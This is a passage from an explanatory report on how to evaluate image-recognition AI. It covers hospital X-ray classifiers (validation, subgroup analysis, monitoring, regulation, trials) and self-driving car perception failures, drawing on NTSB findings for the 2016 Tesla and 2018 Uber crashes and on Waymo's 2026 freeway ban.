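The detection rate is close to what the developer promised, but false alarms have doubled. Raising the threshold would reduce them but cause more missed cases. The evaluator should choose a new threshold on half of the X-rays and check it on the other half.

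Next, the evaluator splits the results by department, scanner, sex and age, and by whether treatment is already visible in the image. If the classifier detects 105 of 110 cases on the wards but only 26 of 40 among outpatients, its overall detection rate is 87%, but its rate among outpatients, who will go home after the X-ray, is only 65%. The outpatient rate has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the hospital needs more outpatient cases before it decides. The evaluator also needs to calculate the AUC within each department, because a classifier can raise its pooled AUC by recognising the scanner.

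The hospital can then run the classifier for a few weeks with its answers hidden from doctors. This shows how many pictures it rejects and how long it takes on the hospital's own network. Rejected pictures and delays were the main difficulties in Thailand.

### Monitoring after installation

A classifier that passes testing can still get worse when the hospital replaces a scanner or its patients change. The easiest warning sign to track is the share of X-rays it flags. If it normally flags 240 of 2,000 a month, chance alone will usually keep the number between about 212 and 268. A jump to 330 after the hospital installs a new scanner should be investigated, though a bad flu season could also cause it. The number can stay steady even as the classifier gets worse, because missed cases and false alarms can rise together. Radiologists therefore need to re-read a random sample regularly, including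 X-rays that the classifier did not flag.

Testers can easily make the mistake of leaving out X-rays that the classifier did not flag. Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia, the classifier flags 80 of them, and only flagged patients get further tests. The hospital will record only 80 cases, and the classifier will appear to have detected all of them. Labels taken from doctors' reports can also hide the classifier's errors if the doctors saw its answer first, because they may have followed it.

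### How often developers test elsewhere, and how much accuracy falls

External validation is still uncommon in published research. *CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites a count in which only 6% of studies of diagnostic image classifiers had done it. *From promise to practice* (Fotis, Lalwani and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI for abdominal scans, found it in fewer than 20% of more than 220 validation studies. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found it in 18.8% of 213 studies, none of which reported how accuracy changed with noise, lower resolution or a different source of scans.

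When researchers test classifiers at other hospitals, accuracy usually falls, but often only slightly. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found a median AUC drop of about 0.03, but it reviewed only six studies, and only four of those gave AUCs for both settings. It also cites an earlier review of 86 algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

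As with the inked moles, a small drop in AUC can accompany a large change in errors, so evaluators also need the error rates at the threshold in use. The worst case in the 2025 review was a neck fracture detector whose specificity, the share of patients without a fracture it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70% on older patients. Among 1,000 such patients, it would raise 300 false alarms instead of 60. It still detected 86% of the fractures. The test used only 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

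Some classifiers work well on images from other hospitals. *CheXpedition* tested the ten best available entries from a Stanford chest X-ray competition on the 420 NIH X-rays from the CheXNeXt study. Their average AUC was 0.897, compared with 0.924 on Stanford's own test. At the same false alarm rate as the radiologists, they detected more cases for four of five findings, although the difference was negligible for one of the four. Each entry combined 8 to 32 networks, and specialists had carefully labelled the test X-rays, so an ordinary hospital might not get the same result.

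Training on images from many hospitals is the best-supported remedy. In the 2025 review, the accuracy of a bone cancer classifier trained on images from several hospitals fell from 92.3% to 91.1% at new ones. Adding artificial lesions to the training scans raised a multiple sclerosis detector's AUC on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933. The weakness that Zech and colleagues found is therefore smaller in the better systems of 2025 and 2026, but nobody can identify those systems from internal scores.

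### What regulators ask for

By late 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 691 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, according to Suleman and colleagues. The 2020 article on the Thai clinics reported that American and European rules focused on accuracy and did not require evidence that a device improved patients' health.

Most imaging software in the United States reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. FDA draft guidance from January 2025 recommends testing on data independent of the training data, reporting results separately for subgroups of patients and planning how to monitor the product after sale. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence before sale and continued data collection afterwards.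 The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, adds requirements for data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness from August 2027 for devices that need outside review. None of these rules requires the manufacturer to test the product at every hospital that buys it, which leaves that testing to the hospital.

### Trials in which the tools succeeded

Prospective studies, which set the method first and then enrol patients, give much stronger evidence than tests on stored images. IDx-DR, the retinal program that the FDA allowed in 2018, was tested this way on 900 patients in ordinary clinics. According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, it detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, the program would correctly refer about 87, miss 13 and refer 84 others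 unnecessarily. A competing program, EyeArt, detected 95.5% of such patients in the study behind its 2020 clearance, and British researchers later tested it on 30,000 consecutive patients at three screening centres.

These retinal figures measure agreement with specialists. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that developers should also have to show better outcomes for patients, which requires comparing care with and without the tool. Breast screening has come closest to providing this evidence. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with software that assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. In the first results, published in 2023, screening with the software found 244 cancers, compared with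 203 without it, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

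## Judging image recognition in cars on public roads

A car travelling at 45 mph covers 66 feet every second, so a recognition error can quickly become an accident. Whether it does depends on the planning software that chooses a path around the recognised objects, any separate emergency braking system, and any person watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined all of these in two fatal crashes.

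### Florida, May 2016

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck's trailer as the truck turned left across the car's path. The car passed under the trailer, and the impact tore off the car's roof and killed its driver. The driver was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane, holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the last minutes before the crash from data stored in the car.

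| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 min 11 s | The driver switches on automatic steering |
| 1 min 51 s | He sets the speed to 74 mph, on a road with a 65 mph limit, and does not touch the controls again |
| 1 min 35 s | From here on, the car detects no vehicle ahead |
| 10.4 s | The two drivers can first see each other over a rise in the road |
| 0 s | The car hits the trailer at 74 mph without braking or steering |

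The truck started its turn after the Tesla came over the rise, so the Tesla driver had less than 10.4 seconds to see the trailer in his way. The NTSB still concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

The car's records contain no sign that the software detected the trailer. Emergency braking was on, but Tesla had designed it for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. If the camera picked up an object that the software could not classify as a vehicle, the car braked only if the radar detected the object too. The camera images that investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event, so they don't show whether the camera missed the trailer or the software discarded it.

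The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, asked a dozen makers of emergency braking systems about their products. None had designed them to brake for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. On a test track, the Tesla avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither it nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. The agency found no defect, because the system had worked as designed.

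Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by measuring the force of his hands on the steering wheel. It detected his hands for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was active, and gave seven visual warnings and six chimes. The NTSB called steering force a poor measure of attention because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. It attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's overreliance on the automation, which Autopilot's design had allowed.

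Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, where no traffic crosses. The software could identify the type of road from GPS and map data, but it would have allowed automatic steering at up to 90 mph on the road where the crash happened, which had side roads and driveways. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers make the software work only on the types of road it was designed for. Tesla shortened how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel, but Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 hit another truck that was crossing a Florida highway, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

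### Arizona, March 2018

The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe detected her before it hit her. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The sequence of events below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

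| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown | Switched between standing still and along the next lane | Continued |
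| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | The operator took the wheel |
| 0 | | | Hit her at 39 mph |

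The label changed at least half a dozen times and was never "pedestrian". The planning software made this much worse by discarding an object's past positions whenever its label changed. Suppose an object is 20 feet to the left of the car's path and a second later 15 feet to the left. It is moving towards the path at 5 feet per second and will reach it in three seconds. If the label changed between the two positions, the software had only the second one, could not calculate a speed, and assumed that the object was standing still. When the label stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed that an object labelled as a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane.

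Uber also did not design the software to account for people crossing away from crosswalks. Yet its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and their training covered it.

### Separating recognition from the other causes

| | Florida, 2016 | Arizona, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | No record of detecting the trailer | Detected the woman 5.6 seconds ahead but kept changing the label |
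| Planning rules | Kept the set speed on an apparently empty road | Discarded past positions and held back emergency braking |
| Emergency braking | On, but not designed for crossing traffic | The car's factory-fitted system was off |
| Human driver | Did not brake or steer | Looked down for about five of the last six seconds |

Uber had added the one-second hold because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After that second, the software braked hard only if this would prevent the collision, not if it would just make it less severe. The operator received no warning when the hold began.

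Removing the hold alone would have helped little. The software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the force could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum allowed force, and only 1.2 seconds were left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within those limits would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph, or to about 24 mph if the force could have built up four times as fast, as Uber allowed after the crash.

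Much more was possible in the seconds before. The distance needed to stop is

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and travelling at 66 feet per second. The label had changed twice by then. Braking at 0.3 g, less than half the maximum the software allowed, would have stopped the car in about 225 feet. A rule to brake gently whenever the label of an object near the road kept changing could therefore have prevented the death, even though the recognition was still wrong.

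The Volvo's own emergency braking might also have prevented the crash. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the test software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a British research centre's track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the car also stopped in time or slowed significantly.

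The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also cited research finding that people monitor automation poorly, especially when it rarely fails. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one.

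After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, to expect people to cross anywhere, and to brake without the earlier built-in delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. This is weak evidence that the software would work in other scenes, because Uber already knew which scene it had to fix. Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with two operators per car, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

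### Running the check

When a city decides whether a company may test driverless cars on its streets, the evaluator first asks for the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the company built the system. The evaluator then finds out whether the software or a person enforces each condition. Uber's software would not drive off its mapped routes, but operators had to judge the weather, and the company did not restrict driving in the dark. The list of conditions should also include the behaviour the cars will encounter, such as people crossing between junctions.

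The evaluator next tests scenes that are too rare to affect an average score. The evaluator combines objects, movements and lighting, such as a person pushing a bicycle across an unmarked road at night, and stages each scene on a closed track with a dummy. If the car stops in all 60 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. At that rate, a fleet that meets the scene once a day could fail up to 18 times a year. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure, which is practical only in simulation. The simulation should replay real sensor recordings instead of assuming perfect sensors.

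Each test has to cover a sequence of frames, because a classifier that is right in 90% of frames can still change its answer too often for the software to track an object. The evaluator records how many seconds before a possible collision the software starts to predict the object's path correctly and keeps doing so. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, this was 1.2 seconds, although the software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Low confidence scores can serve as a warning at night only if they are calibrated for night scenes, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs may miss a combination of familiar things, such as a person pushing a bicycle.

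The company then has to state what the car does when recognition is unstable. Under a sound rule, the car keeps the object's past positions even if its label changes, assumes that the object may move into the road, and slows early and gently. But a car that brakes for shadows may be hit from behind. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking. The evaluator can run the rule on ordinary recorded drives and count the needless slowdowns per 1,000 miles.

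If a human driver is the backup, the evaluator also measures how long the driver takes to regain control. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact, as in the Tempe crash, comes too late to help. Cameras that track the driver's eyes measure attention better than sensors that detect pressure on the wheel, but they only help if somebody acts on the alerts.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban of 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, as Fortune reported in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026). It also reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The comparison depends on how Waymo chose the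 comparable drivers, but the gap is large, and the mileage is far greater than that of any test programme in 2018.

Even so, the cars repeatedly drove into freeway roadworks. In *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, Curry (2026) counts 13 incidents in April and May in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo kept its cars off freeways, recalled the software and later resumed service. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

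The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from California freeways from 11 November. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said in a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on city streets continue.

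The crash figures and the ban are compatible because rare scenes barely affect an average over all miles. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a freeway closure, and the cars have injury crashes at ten times the overall human rate on those miles. The overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 81.9%. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence about ordinary driving on the roads it serves but weak evidence about closures. Recognition errors in cars have become much less dangerous on average since 2018, but rare scenes are still a problem, and the software recall did not fix the problem with freeway closures.

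The public accounts do not show whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and planned badly. The difference matters for the repair, because more pictures of traffic cones will not correct a faulty planning rule. California's new rules, described in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, require driverless cars to stay out of a designated area during a public safety incident. Any already inside must leave, so a car that receives the boundary does not have to recognise the danger itself.

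For freeways, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no date for a decision. Waymo is still testing there with specialists behind the wheel.
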